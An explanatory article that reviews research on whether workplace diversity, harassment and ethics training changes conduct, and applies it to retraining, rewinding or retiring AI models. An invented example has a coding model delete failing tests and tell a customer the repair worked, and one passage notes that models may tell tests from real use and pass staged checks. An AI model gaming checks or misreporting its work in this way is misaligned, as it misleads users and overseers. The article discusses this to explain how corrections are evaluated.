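# Does corrective training change behavior? Evidence from workplaces, and what it implies for retraining or retiring AI models

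## What is corrective training, and what would show that it worked?

Corrective training is meant to stop a known or feared kind of misconduct. Employers give it to whole workforces, in yearly courses on harassment, diversity, ethics or data security, and to individuals caught misbehaving. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something comparable when one of their models (the trained programs behind chatbots and similar products) misbehaves. They may train the model further and keep it in use instead of withdrawing it. Both kinds of training aim to change conduct, meaning what a person or a model does in real situations, rather than attitudes, knowledge or answers on a test.

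Two invented cases illustrate corrective training. In the first, a sales manager at an insurance company keeps mocking a colleague's accent, and the colleague complains. Human resources sends the manager on a half-day course about respect at work. The manager rates the course four stars out of five, answers 19 of 20 quiz questions correctly and returns to work the next morning. In the second, an AI developer's coding model, which customers use to repair software, fails to fix a customer's program. It deletes the automatic tests that showed the program failing, then tells the customer that the repair worked. Engineers train the model further on a few thousand examples of such jobs done honestly and run checks patterned on the incident. The model passes, and customers are using it again within a week.

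So far, the insurer knows only that the manager can recognize right answers in a classroom, and the developer that the model behaves well on checks its engineers wrote with the incident in mind. To trust either result, they would need to see how the manager and the model behave in ordinary work some months later, and have some idea of how they would have behaved without the training. A surface change is an improvement that appears in tests, statements or watched situations but not in conduct elsewhere. The evidence in both cases fits a surface change as well as it fits a real one.

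### Four levels of evidence

Trainers sort such evidence using a scheme developed by Donald Kirkpatrick of the University of Wisconsin. *Techniques for Evaluating Training Programs* (Kirkpatrick, 1960) divided evaluation into four steps: reaction, learning, behavior and results. The field now calls them the four levels, or the Kirkpatrick model. The definitions below are condensed from *An Introduction to The New World Kirkpatrick® Model* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2022), and the last two columns apply them to the invented cases.

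| Level | Definition | The sales manager | The coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | How far participants find the training favorable, engaging and relevant to their jobs | Four stars out of five | No counterpart |
| Learning | How far they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment | 19 of 20 on the quiz, perhaps a sincere promise | Answers, when asked, that deleting tests is wrong; passes the staged checks |
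| Behavior | How far they apply the training back on the job | What the manager says to colleagues in the spring | What the model does the next time a repair fails |
| Results | How far the targeted outcomes occur | Whether the colleague, and others like them, stay | Whether customers get working software and true reports |

Conduct belongs to the behavior level. Organizations tend to have more evidence from the levels above it in the table because that evidence is easier to collect. Kirkpatrick observed in 1960 that nearly all training directors measured reaction because it was so easy to do. He warned that even very favorable reactions gave "no assurance that any learning has taken place", let alone a change in behavior.

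People can learn what a course teaches without using it at work. The third part of Kirkpatrick's *Techniques For Evaluating Training Programs* (1960) begins with a foreman named Herman, who attended a one-week course on human relations for supervisors. Herman was always the first to raise his hand and had every answer. Kirkpatrick thought he would like to work for such a man, then found that a cousin of his did. According to the cousin, Herman might know all the principles but did not practice them, and showed little regard for the feelings or ideas of the people under him.

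Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*, distinguish between "can do" and "does do". They count a role play at the end of a course as learning, however lifelike, because the trainee performs it during the training. They count only what the trainee later does on the job as behavior, which they call transfer. They explain the gap by saying that a test can measure whether someone has acquired knowledge, but not whether the workplace will let that person use it.

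A quiz can also miss the problem in misconduct cases because the person may already know the rule. The sales manager very likely knew before the course that mocking an accent was wrong. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick complain that organizations keep sending poor performers back to training on the assumption that they don't know what to do, when the more common cause is a lack of motivation or something in their surroundings. The two run a firm that sells training evaluation, and they give no figures for which cause is more common. Still, the cause matters, because a quiz can detect ignorance, but a perfect score doesn't show that the problem is fixed if ignorance didn't cause it.

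Outside authorities have begun to ask for both kinds of evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) guides prosecutors who are deciding whether to charge a company. It tells them to ask whether the company tested employees on what they had learned, and also whether it evaluated the training's effect on "employee behavior or operations".

Results are what the organization wants in the end, but they depend on much besides training. Pay or the local job market may determine whether the insurer's staff stay, and Alliger and colleagues judge that most training efforts cannot directly affect results of this kind.

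### What the training has to be compared with

Even a good record of behavior can't show that training worked without a comparison. Kirkpatrick asked evaluators to appraise job performance before the course and again at least three months after it, and to include a control group that did not get the training. An evaluator who compares only before and after will usually overstate the course's effect, especially when the employer picked people for it because of a complaint.

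Imagine a firm of 1,000 people. Each year 900 of them run a 2% risk of drawing a complaint, through bad luck or a rare lapse, and the other 100, the habitual offenders, run a 30% risk. The firm can expect complaints about 48 people in the first year, 18 of them from the large group and 30 from the small one. It sends all 48 on a course that has no effect whatever. The next year, only about nine of the 48 will draw a complaint again. Complaints about the trained employees have fallen by four-fifths and the course did none of it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: people singled out at their worst moment tend to look better later. (Complaint counts have a further defect, which is that they measure reporting along with conduct. A good course on harassment might encourage victims to come forward, and so push the count up while harassment falls.)

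The difficulty can be put exactly. Write Y₁ for a person's later conduct with the course and Y₀ for the same person's conduct without it. The effect of the course is Y₁ − Y₀, and nobody ever observes both. What an evaluator can observe is the average among trained people and the average among untrained people, and the gap between those averages has two parts:

average Y₁ of the trained − average Y₀ of the untrained = average effect on the trained + (average Y₀ of the trained − average Y₀ of the untrained)

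The part in parentheses is the difference that would have existed without the course. The course will look useless or harmful if the firm sends its worst offenders, and very effective if keen employees volunteer.

A field experiment randomly assigns real people in their real setting to training or to a comparison group. The groups then differ beforehand only by chance, and those differences shrink as the groups grow. Regression to the mean, a new boss or a scandal in the news will affect both groups alike, so comparing the groups removes those effects. In the imaginary firm, an experimenter who trained a random 24 of the 48 would expect between four and five repeat complaints in each half, and would see no sign that the course had worked.

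A panel study uses records instead. Researchers follow many firms over many years, note when each one introduced a program, and compare the change in those firms with the change over the same years in firms that had no program. This removes the effects of anything constant about a firm and anything that affects all firms equally, but not the effects of other changes inside a firm that coincide with the training. For example, a company that introduces a harassment course just after losing a lawsuit may also have replaced its managers, and researchers would then attribute the combined effect to the course.

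Panel studies still have some advantages over field experiments. They can follow whole organizations for decades and track outcomes such as who holds management jobs, while field experiments often last weeks or months with a single employer. People in an experiment's two groups also talk to one another, which can blur the difference between them. Random assignment also doesn't fix a poor outcome measure. An experiment that ends in a questionnaire can reliably estimate the training's effect on people's answers, but it doesn't show whether their behavior changed.

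### How developers make a language model

A language model produces text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. It is a large network of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model responds to the text it receives. An automated training procedure sets them by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights a little whenever it makes a mistake.

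Most of that happens in pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but is not an assistant. The *LLM literacy series*, an explainer from the University of New Mexico, gives the example message "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" A base model treats this as text to continue, because nothing in its training has marked it as one side of a conversation.

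The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows fine-tuning or alternates with it. In RL, the model attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts it toward whatever scores well. On coding tasks, the score can come from an automatic check on whether the program passes its tests. The invented model might have picked up its habit at this stage. If an attempt deleted the failing tests, and the checker found no failures and gave full marks, the procedure would have made that sort of move more likely. No engineer wanted this, and no engineer can remove the tendency by deleting a line of code, because it is spread through the model's weights.

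During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one point in its training. With a checkpoint from just before the corrective training, they can give the corrected and uncorrected models the same thousand tasks and compare the results. Employers have no such copy of a worker, so a workplace field experiment can only compare the average results of trained and untrained groups. The developer's comparison may lack a real setting, however, because the tasks are usually invented for the test.

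### Patch, rewind or retire

A developer can patch a model that has misbehaved, meaning correct the problem while keeping the same model in use. The patch may be more fine-tuning, or more RL with the loophole it exploited closed. It may also be a safeguard around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain actions or a monitor that checks the model's actions, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of misbehavior. Patching is easy to adopt because developers already update models after release and can do so without repeating pretraining. However, it leaves open whether new training has removed the old tendency or only suppressed it.

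Rewinding means going back to an earlier checkpoint and training again with the suspected cause removed. The engineers in the invented case would load the copy they saved before RL on coding tasks, rewrite the tasks so that deleting a test earns no reward, and run that stage again. Whether this works depends on whether they identified the right cause. If the habit came from something in the pretraining text, the earlier checkpoint has it too. Going back to before pretraining means building a new model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

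Retiring a model means withdrawing it from use, whether or not the developer keeps the weights. A developer can do this fully only if it controls the copies, because it cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download. The model's replacement may also have the same fault if it is trained on the same faulty tasks.

For employers, a course or closer supervision resembles a patch, and dismissal resembles retirement. Rewinding has no human counterpart.

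### Does it last, does it carry over, is it real?

The same three questions apply to the manager and the model: does the change last, does it carry over to new situations, and is it real or shown only when somebody is watching? Researchers have long studied the first two questions in workplace training. Grossman (2011) describes the transfer of training as involving the "maintenance" and "generalization" of what people learned, as well as its use on the job.

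Whether a correction lasts depends on somewhat different things in the two cases. The manager will forget parts of the course, and old habits and old colleagues will encourage the previous behavior, so an appraisal after three months needs another after a year or more. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, but later training can weaken or remove the correction when the developer updates the model or a customer fine-tunes it for another purpose.

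The insurer hopes the correction will carry over to other situations, so that a course about accents also affects how the manager treats a colleague with a disability. The developer likewise hopes that a model trained not to delete software tests will also not invent figures in a sales report. Both can check this with a held-out test, which is unlike anything used in the correction and is set aside for this purpose. Engineers commonly alternate between training and testing until the scores are good enough, but a test used to guide training in this way is no longer a good check on the results.

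Corrective training can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that training even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects. In its example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that does not serve the person, might come to put protecting itself from blame ahead of the needs of the people it talks to.

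Whether a change is real is the hardest of these things to establish, because checking for good behavior can produce it. Kirkpatrick described an early study of people that avoided this problem. C. E. Blocker studied 15 supervisors at an insurance company for three months after a course on democratic leadership, using the written records they had to keep of their 376 interviews with employees. The supervisors did not know that anyone would use the records to evaluate the course, so they could not have been acting for the evaluator's benefit. The design still had a weakness, since Kirkpatrick's account mentions no untrained group for comparison.

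The same problem arises with AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training environments can be hard to tell apart from real usage. A model that treats the two differently could pass every staged check and still delete a customer's tests. The developer in the invented case would therefore learn most from real customer jobs, particularly those where the repair failed.

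## Do diversity and harassment courses change conduct at work?

Researchers have evaluated diversity courses many times, but mostly by questioning trainees soon afterward. *Does Diversity Training Increase Corporate Diversity?*, a working paper by the sociologists Kalev and Dobbin, summarizes earlier reviews, including a 2008 review by Kulik and Roberson that covered 31 studies of courses in organizations. Knowledge or attitudes improved in 27 of the studies, usually modestly, and none of the 31 followed trainees for more than a year.

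*Prejudice Reduction* (2021), by Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues, reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019 on a wide range of methods for reducing prejudice. About three-quarters tested brief, light-touch methods whose long-term effect is unknown. The reviewers also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with welcome results were more likely to be published, and noted that the most ambitious experiments often found limited effects. The average published result therefore probably overstates how well such methods work.

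Far fewer studies have randomly assigned people to a course and then recorded what they did at work. Two large studies, one in an international company and one in the New York City police, give the clearest evidence on conduct.

### A one-hour course in 63 countries

*The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports the company experiment. In early 2017 a large global organization invited 10,983 of its salaried employees by email to take an online course on inclusive leadership. Attendance was voluntary, but the organization strongly encouraged it and booked each employee an appointment by default. 3,016 people in 63 countries, 27% of those invited, agreed to join the research and began the course.

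The researchers randomly assigned these volunteers to a course about bias or a placebo course of similar length and style. The bias course explained how stereotypes work and how they affect offices. It showed participants their results on an Implicit Association Test, a sorting task meant to reveal how strongly a person links men with careers. It then taught ways to resist stereotypes, which participants practiced on workplace scenarios. One version of the bias course dealt only with gender, and another also covered race, age, sexual orientation and obesity. Their results differed little, so the main analysis combines them. The placebo course taught active listening and psychological safety, which is a team's confidence that its members can speak up without suffering for it. Half of the participants finished within 68 minutes.

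In a survey at the end of the course, trained employees scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the placebo group on support for women, which included willingness to admit that discrimination still exists. That difference would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Intentions to behave inclusively, measured by asking what people would do in ten office situations, rose by about the same amount. Employees outside the United States accounted for both gains. Americans, who had started out more supportive, showed no clear change on either measure. The only attitude that improved in every group was people's willingness to admit that they were as biased as everyone else.

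To measure conduct, the company ran three programs that employees had no reason to connect with the course. The researchers counted the choices of all 3,016 people, including those who dropped out partway.

| Weeks after sign-up closed | What employees could do | Effect across all employees | Where a change appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Name up to five colleagues for informal mentoring over coffee | No detectable change in the number of women named | US women named about 0.2 more women each |
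| 6 | Nominate a colleague for excellence | No detectable change in the number of women named | US employees named more members of racial minorities; minority employees accounted for this |
| 14 | Volunteer for a 15-minute call with a new hire, described at random as a man or a woman | No detectable change in preference | Female employees came to favor the female new hire |

Sign-up lasted six weeks, so for the people who took the course earliest, the last of these choices came up to 20 weeks later.

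Attitudes and conduct therefore changed in different people. A company that judged the course by its closing survey would have concluded that it worked best outside the United States, among groups whose behavior did not measurably change. The employees whose behavior did change were mainly women and minorities, who are not usually the people employers have in mind when they buy a course against bias. American women used the coffee program largely to approach senior colleagues of either sex, which suggests that the course prompted them to look after their own careers. That may be a benefit, but it is different from men treating women better.

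Some of the smaller effects may also be due to chance. The researchers examined several outcomes in several groups, and with that many comparisons a few will look significant by luck. The preference for female new hires barely passed the usual test, which allows a 5% risk of a false alarm. The increase in coffee invitations by American women is more reliable, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in a thousand trials.

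On the other hand, the experiment may understate what a course can do, because the placebo was itself a course about inclusion, and the researchers sent both groups the same weekly text messages about inclusive leadership for 12 weeks. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of teaching people about stereotypes, and the gap between trained and wholly untrained staff could be larger. Chang and colleagues also found no sign of backlash, which they suggest was partly because attendance was voluntary and the workforce was already fairly progressive.

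The experiment shows that willing people can spend an hour learning about bias, endorse what they have learned, and make much the same choices about women afterward. It is a limited guide to corrective training, because nearly three-quarters of the invited employees did not take part, and an employer's worst offenders may well have been among them. The experiment does not show how the sales manager who mocked a colleague's accent would respond to a compulsory course.

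### Police officers and implicit bias

In February 2018, the New York City Police Department began requiring all of its 36,000 officers to take a one-day course on implicit bias, which means stereotypes that affect a person's judgment without the person noticing. The course, called Fair and Impartial Policing, explained the research and taught strategies for managing such bias, including slowing down before acting.

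In *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD*, Worden, McLean and colleagues (2020) evaluated the course among patrol officers, who took it between May 2018 and April 2019. The department could not train them all at once, so it grouped their commands into clusters and trained the clusters in random order. Officers still waiting served as the comparison for those already trained. This approach, called a stepped-wedge design, suits an employer that intends to train everybody, because nobody permanently misses the course. But it leaves a shrinking comparison group and makes the analysis sensitive to anything else that changes during the year.

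Officers learned some of what the course taught. The researchers surveyed some groups before the day's training and others after it. The share who agreed that stereotypes could influence their dealings with people without their awareness was 33% before the course and 55% after it, so almost half were unpersuaded of the course's central point. Changes in motivation and in concern about discrimination were small.

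In a follow-up survey 2 to 13 months after the training, 27% of officers said they had frequently tried to use the strategies in the past month, and 31% said they sometimes had. If those answers were accurate and the strategies worked, the share of stops, frisks, searches, arrests, summonses and uses of force involving Black or Hispanic people should have fallen after officers took the course. The researchers checked the department's records and found little evidence that it did, either overall or among the officers who knew most about bias or cared most about avoiding it. They also found no sign that the training backfired.

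A later version of the analysis, in *Implicit Bias Training for Police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024), covered 14,471 officers. None of its estimated effects was statistically significant.

The null result has several possible explanations. Worden and colleagues stress that many things influence a decision to stop or arrest someone, so a small effect of one day's training could easily go undetected. The department was also carrying out court-ordered reforms at the time. Officers have implicit biases, as other people do, but no research had directly tied those biases to racial gaps in enforcement. If the gaps have another cause, such as where the department sends its patrols, even a perfect course on implicit bias would not change them. Neither the department nor the company that supplied the course had listed changing officers' behavior as an objective.

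The researchers think poor delivery is an unlikely explanation, because the supplier's own instructors taught the course. Lack of support from supervisors doesn't fit well either, because slightly more than half of the sergeants surveyed said they raised implicit bias at roll call. The researchers find it more plausible that eight hours gave officers too little practice. A majority of the officers who answered the survey said they were applying the training, but the records showed no detectable difference in whom officers stopped or arrested.

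The limited results from other departments agree. Lai and Lisnek (2023), in *The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers’ Beliefs*, studied 3,764 officers around the country who took a one-day workshop from the Anti-Defamation League, a nonprofit that campaigns against antisemitism and other bigotry. Right after the workshop, officers knew more about bias, were more concerned and intended to do more about it. A month later they still knew more, but the added concern had faded, and they were not using the recommended strategies any more than before.

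Lai regards this workshop as one of the best available in the country, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Commonly used police diversity training unlikely to change officers’ behavior, study finds* (2023). It has an 80-page manual and two highly trained facilitators, and it lasts a full day, while many diversity courses take one to three hours. The Anti-Defamation League helped pay for the study, so a hostile sponsor is an unlikely explanation for the disappointing result. The evidence is still weaker than the evidence from New York, because Lai and Lisnek compared officers with their own earlier answers and had no records of what the officers did on patrol. Their conclusion that such training is unlikely to change police behavior is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, since officers who don't report acting differently probably aren't.

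### What happened at 800 firms after they introduced training

Frank Dobbin of Harvard and Alexandra Kalev of Tel Aviv University have studied the question with data that span decades instead of weeks. In 2002 interviewers telephoned personnel managers at a national sample of US workplaces, most with more than 100 workers, and asked when each workplace had started or ended several dozen practices, including diversity training. Two-thirds of those approached took part. Dobbin and Kalev matched the answers to the yearly reports employers file with the federal government on the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers. The matched data cover about 800 workplaces from 1971 to 2002, with around 17,500 yearly records.

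For their outcome they chose the makeup of management, on the grounds that managers hold authority and that management has resisted integration more than other jobs. In simplified form, the model in Kalev and Dobbin's working paper is:

log odds that a manager belongs to the group (firm i, year t + 2) = firm constant + year constant + β × (1 if firm i has the course in year t, 0 if not) + controls

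The odds are the number of managers in the group divided by the number outside it. The two constants, called fixed effects, remove whatever is constant about a workplace and whatever affects all workplaces in the same year. The controls cover factors that vary within a firm, such as lawsuits, mentoring programs and the local supply of workers. β is the remaining average difference in the years after a firm introduces the course. The two-year delay gives the course time to work.

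After mandatory diversity training for managers, Black women's odds of being managers fell by about 9% (β = −0.094, and e^−0.094 ≈ 0.91). Black women held 1.3% of management jobs in the average record, so a relative fall of 9% would take them to about 1.2%. Asian American women's odds fell by about 7%, and no other group's changed significantly. After voluntary training, the odds rose by about 16% for Black men and Asian American women, 15% for Asian American men and 9% for Hispanic men. Dobbin and Kalev's 2016 article for business readers, *Why Diversity Programs Fail*, gives a somewhat lower range for the same four groups, 9% to 13% after five years.

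The contrast between mandatory and voluntary courses has become the best-known finding of this research, but the results for voluntary courses are fragile. Four-fifths of the firms that trained their managers made attendance compulsory, so the voluntary estimates depend on only about 330 of the 17,500 yearly records. In the same model, white women's odds fell by about 8% after voluntary training, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

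Course content also seems to matter. Where mandatory training covered only the law and correct procedure, the odds fell by about 17% for white women and for Asian American women. Where it covered only cultural understanding, the odds rose for white women and for Black, Hispanic and Asian American men. These groups of firms are small too, with roughly 50 in each. Kalev and Dobbin conclude that even the best-designed training has weaker effects than measures such as mentoring and targeted recruitment.

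### Harassment courses

Sexual harassment is hard to count because perpetrators hide it and most victims never file a complaint. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) cites three surveys that asked US federal workers about six specific kinds of harassment. In 1980, when training was almost unknown in the federal government, 42% of women said they had experienced at least one of these in the past two years. In 1987, after three-quarters of federal workers had completed training, the figure was again 42%, and in 1994 it was 44%. These results are discouraging, but there was no untrained group of federal workers for comparison, and women may also have become more willing to mention incidents they would once have dismissed.

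Studies of individual courses mostly measure participants' answers to questions. *The Unexpected Effects of a Sexual Harassment Educational Program* (2001), by Shereen Bingham and Lisa Scherer, evaluated a program for university employees. Participants knew more about harassment afterwards, but the men who took part were less likely than other men to regard coercing a subordinate as harassment, less willing to report harassment and more likely to blame the victim. Women showed no such reaction. The study suggests that a course can teach its facts and still worsen some participants' attitudes, but it did not measure whether any of these men later harassed anyone.

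More recent fieldwork has found some benefits from training but has not settled whether it changes conduct. *Testing the effectiveness of interactive training on sexual harassment and assault* compares field staff at a US state agency who took a 90-minute session with colleagues who did not. The training increased staff's knowledge of how to prevent harassment and their confidence that they could do so, and both gains lasted several months. Their intentions improved less. The researchers had also predicted that behavior would improve, but they do not list it among the gains.

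Dobbin and Kalev get around the measurement problem by tracking how many women are in management. Harassment often drives women out of their jobs, so that number should rise after a program that reduces harassment and fall after one that makes it worse. They applied this test to the same 800 or so workplaces, distinguishing courses for all employees from courses for managers. Employee courses typically list forbidden behavior and its penalties, while manager courses treat trainees as people who will need to spot trouble among others and step in. The study also covered grievance procedures, which let employees file a formal complaint and ask for a hearing.

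The table shows these results beside those for diversity training. The figures for the two harassment courses come from *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020). "No clear change" means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Program introduced | White women in management | Black women | Hispanic women | Asian American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
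| Diversity training for managers, mandatory | No clear change | −9% | No clear change | −7% |
| Diversity training for managers, voluntary | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | +16% |
| Harassment training for all employees | −5% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Harassment training for managers | +6% | +5% | No clear change | +5% |
| Harassment grievance procedure | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Decrease |

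The effects behind these averages varied widely with the share of management jobs held by women. In workplaces where that share was below about 7%, a new grievance procedure preceded a 14% fall among Black women managers and a 10% fall among Hispanic and Asian American women managers. Dobbin and Kalev blame retaliation, citing a survey of federal workers in which two-thirds of the women who had complained said they suffered for it. White women gained most from manager training in those same workplaces, by an estimated 16%. Black, Hispanic and Asian American women gained 14% to 16% only where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs.

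### Does a change in management reveal a change in harassment?

The last step in this reasoning is doubtful, because women's share of management can change for reasons other than harassment. A compulsory course might make male managers nervous about working closely with women, so that they promote fewer of them. Or it might teach women that what they have put up with is unlawful, and some might leave rather than tolerate it. Either outcome would lower the share, and an employer would want to know about it, but neither would mean that the course had increased harassment. The measure also leaves out most of the workforce. If a course stopped supervisors from harassing receptionists and warehouse staff, few of whom were about to become managers, the share would hardly change.

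Dobbin and Kalev consider one such alternative, that managers might learn from the training that the company values equality, and so hire and promote more women. They reason that diversity training for managers would then have the same effect as harassment training for managers, and it doesn't. This is a fair argument against that one explanation.

The pattern for employee training fits Dobbin and Kalev's account less well. They note in their 2020 article that women of color are significantly more likely than white women to experience harassment at work. If forbidden-behavior courses provoked more harassment, women of color should have left in greater numbers, yet only white women lost ground, and mainly in workplaces that already had many women managers. Dobbin and Kalev attribute this to group threat, the idea that men resist most when many women are gaining on them. That could well be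 true, but men can resist women's advancement in many ways besides harassment. Estimates for the smaller groups are also imprecise, since Black, Hispanic and Asian American women each made up less than 2% of managers in the average workplace even in 2002.

The panel therefore gives reasonable grounds to doubt that standard employee courses help women's careers, but much weaker grounds to say that they cause harassment.

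### Which firms introduce training, and why it matters

These firms were not assigned to training at random, and some introduced it because something had gone wrong. A diversity manager at a national beverage company told Dobbin and Kalev that when a business unit had a number of complaints, or a harassment case, its leaders would have everyone in the unit repeat the training. Fixed effects cannot control for problems that arise at about the same time as the training.

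The resulting error could make a course look either worse or better than it is. Suppose women are leaving a company because of one abusive division head, and the company introduces a course but keeps him in his job. Women continue to leave, and the course looks harmful. If a company introduces a course after one unusually bad year, regression to the mean will make the course look effective.

Kalev and Dobbin ran several checks on their diversity results. They repeated the analysis using only firms that adopted a given kind of training at some point, which removes differences between adopters and firms that never adopted it. They also left out firms that had begun training within five years of a discrimination lawsuit, about a fifth of the adopters. The results held both times. Finally, they tested whether management had already begun to change in the three years before a course started, which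 would suggest another cause. It had for a few combinations of course and group, but the overall pattern held.

These checks make it hard to raise the simplest objection, that only firms in legal trouble train their managers. They do less to explain the gap between mandatory and voluntary courses. Minority employees may have been going to advance anyway at companies whose managers voluntarily attend diversity courses. The interviewers also asked only in 2002 whether training was mandatory and what it covered, and the analysis applies those answers to earlier years. Kalev and Dobbin argue that any resulting errors would weaken their findings rather than create them, which would be true if the errors were random.

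The randomized studies partly test the claim that mandatory training backfires. New York trained its whole police force, willing or not, and the evaluators saw no worsening in enforcement. But police stops over one year are a very different outcome from promotions over several years, so both findings could be right. Still, the panel's negative estimates don't prove harm. Both kinds of research find that the ordinary course, taken once with nothing else tied to it, produces no reliable improvement in conduct. Other designs have more hopeful results. In a 2025 experiment by Arslan and colleagues, for example, a short training given to managers just before they chose job candidates led to more diverse hiring.

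### Why employers train regardless

American employers have a legal reason to hold harassment courses, whether or not the courses work. In 1998, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* that an employer is liable for harassment by a supervisor. But if the supervisor did not fire or demote the victim, or take some similar official action, the employer can defend itself by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the protection on offer, such as a complaint procedure.

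The Court did not order anyone to hold courses, but a course and a grievance procedure became the usual way to show reasonable care. As Dobbin and Kalev describe the rulings, companies could protect themselves by having both. Most already had both by 1997, when 75% of US companies had mandatory harassment training and 95% had grievance procedures. The rulings gave them a reason to keep these programs, whatever the results. A company can use an attendance list in court, while a careful study of conduct costs money and might show that the course had failed.

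Courts have reinforced the habit in discrimination cases. Kalev and Dobbin cite a study of 502 class-action settlements between 2000 and 2008, 89% of which required the employer to provide diversity training. After Texaco settled a race discrimination case for $176 million in 1997, the company's court-appointed task force urged it to make continuing training compulsory for supervisors, arguing that those who needed it most were the least likely to volunteer. That worry is sensible, and the 27% turnout in the company experiment illustrates it, but the people who stay away would not necessarily change if they had to attend.

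Chai Feldblum and Victoria Lipnic co-chaired a task force on workplace harassment at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination. In 2016 they concluded that much of the training of the previous 30 years had not worked to prevent harassment because it had focused on avoiding legal liability. They found too little good research to say whether training on its own prevents harassment. They still wanted employers to train, but as part of a wider effort with committed leaders and accountability. They also suggested trying courses that teach bystanders to intervene. Dobbin and Kalev cite studies in which soldiers and students who took such courses reported intervening more often months later, but this evidence is also self-reported.

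## Do ethics and compliance courses reduce misconduct?

The best evidence that teaching ethics can reduce misconduct comes from a licensing exam for US financial advisers. Advisers' misconduct is easier to count than harassment or bias because a public database, BrokerCheck, lists it on each adviser's record. The entries range from failing to warn customers about an investment's risks to forging their signatures or stealing from them. *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) reports that about 8% of people in the business have at least one entry.

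### Advisers who studied more ethics

Financial representatives who want to sell investment advice must pass a set of exams. One of these, the Series 66, has a section on rules and ethics and a technical section on investments and markets. The ethics questions cover an adviser's duty to act in the client's interest. The rules include how advisers may charge and when they may take possession of a client's money. Rules and ethics made up 80% of the questions until 2010, when the exam's designers cut the share to 50% after calls for more technical training.

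Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter used this change in *Can ethics be taught?* (2020) to study whether advisers who had prepared for more ethics questions behaved better afterward. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017. They compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. For example, two advisers might both work in a bank's Phoenix office in 2014, but one qualified in 2009 and the other in 2011. They share an employer and a pool of local customers, so neither a corrupt firm nor a bad year for the markets can explain a difference between them.

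Advisers who had passed the older exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year than those who had passed the newer one. As a hypothetical example, if eight in every thousand advisers with the newer exam offended in a year, about six in every thousand with the older one would. That is a large effect for a change in the mix of exam questions, especially since both groups had to study some ethics. The study doesn't show what would happen if advisers studied none.

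Advisers were not randomly assigned to the two exams. Those who passed the older one had usually been qualified for longer, and some of the worst might have lost their jobs by 2014, which would make the rest look more honest. The researchers controlled for experience, which should reduce this problem. Other differences between the groups could still matter. For example, people who qualified during the financial crisis may have learned caution from it. But few people are likely to have chosen their exam date for its ethics content, so the study largely avoids the bias that arises when keen employees volunteer for courses.

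The exam had the most effect on the least experienced advisers, and little or no effect on people who had committed misconduct as financial representatives before qualifying as advisers. Sutherland concludes that early exposure to rules and ethics prepares people to behave well later. This is encouraging for employers that train newcomers, but much less so for those trying to correct employees who have already committed misconduct.

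### What they did when their employer was caught

In 2016, the public learned that staff at the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to generate fees and meet sales targets. Many of the bank's investment advisers left, especially those who had passed the older exam. Kowaleski and colleagues found the same pattern at other employers hit by scandal. A scandal was also more likely to break at a firm the year after advisers with more ethics training left. Sutherland suggests that employees often see early signs of wrongdoing, such as aggressive selling or a failure to discipline offenders.

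These departures help explain how the exam might have worked. If advisers had learned only which acts break the rules, they would have had no particular reason to leave when colleagues broke them. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that the exam also changed what advisers thought acceptable. In a press release from MIT Sloan, the business school where Sutherland teaches, he says that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct. Alternatively, advisers who had been qualified for longer may have found it easier to get another job. That would explain why they left after a scandal, but it is less clear why they would leave the year before one.

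Candidates who fail the exam cannot become advisers, so they also have a stronger reason to study than employees taking a yearly ethics course, who usually only need to finish it. The result therefore supports teaching ethics to people who must master it before they start a job, but it may not apply to a half-hour online module.

### What studies of ethics courses measure

Several meta-analyses have pooled evaluations of many other ethics courses, in companies, universities and business schools, to estimate their average effect. The estimates range from minimal to moderate. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017), a meta-analysis of business ethics teaching, found that focused, workshop-based programs for professionals were especially effective. It also found "considerable problems" with many of the measures that studies had used to judge success.

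Studies of ethics courses often test what students know or ask them to reason about a written dilemma, so they measure learning rather than behavior. If most of the studies in a meta-analysis do this, its average also measures learning, and adding more studies of the same kind will make that average more precise without showing whether the courses reduce misconduct.

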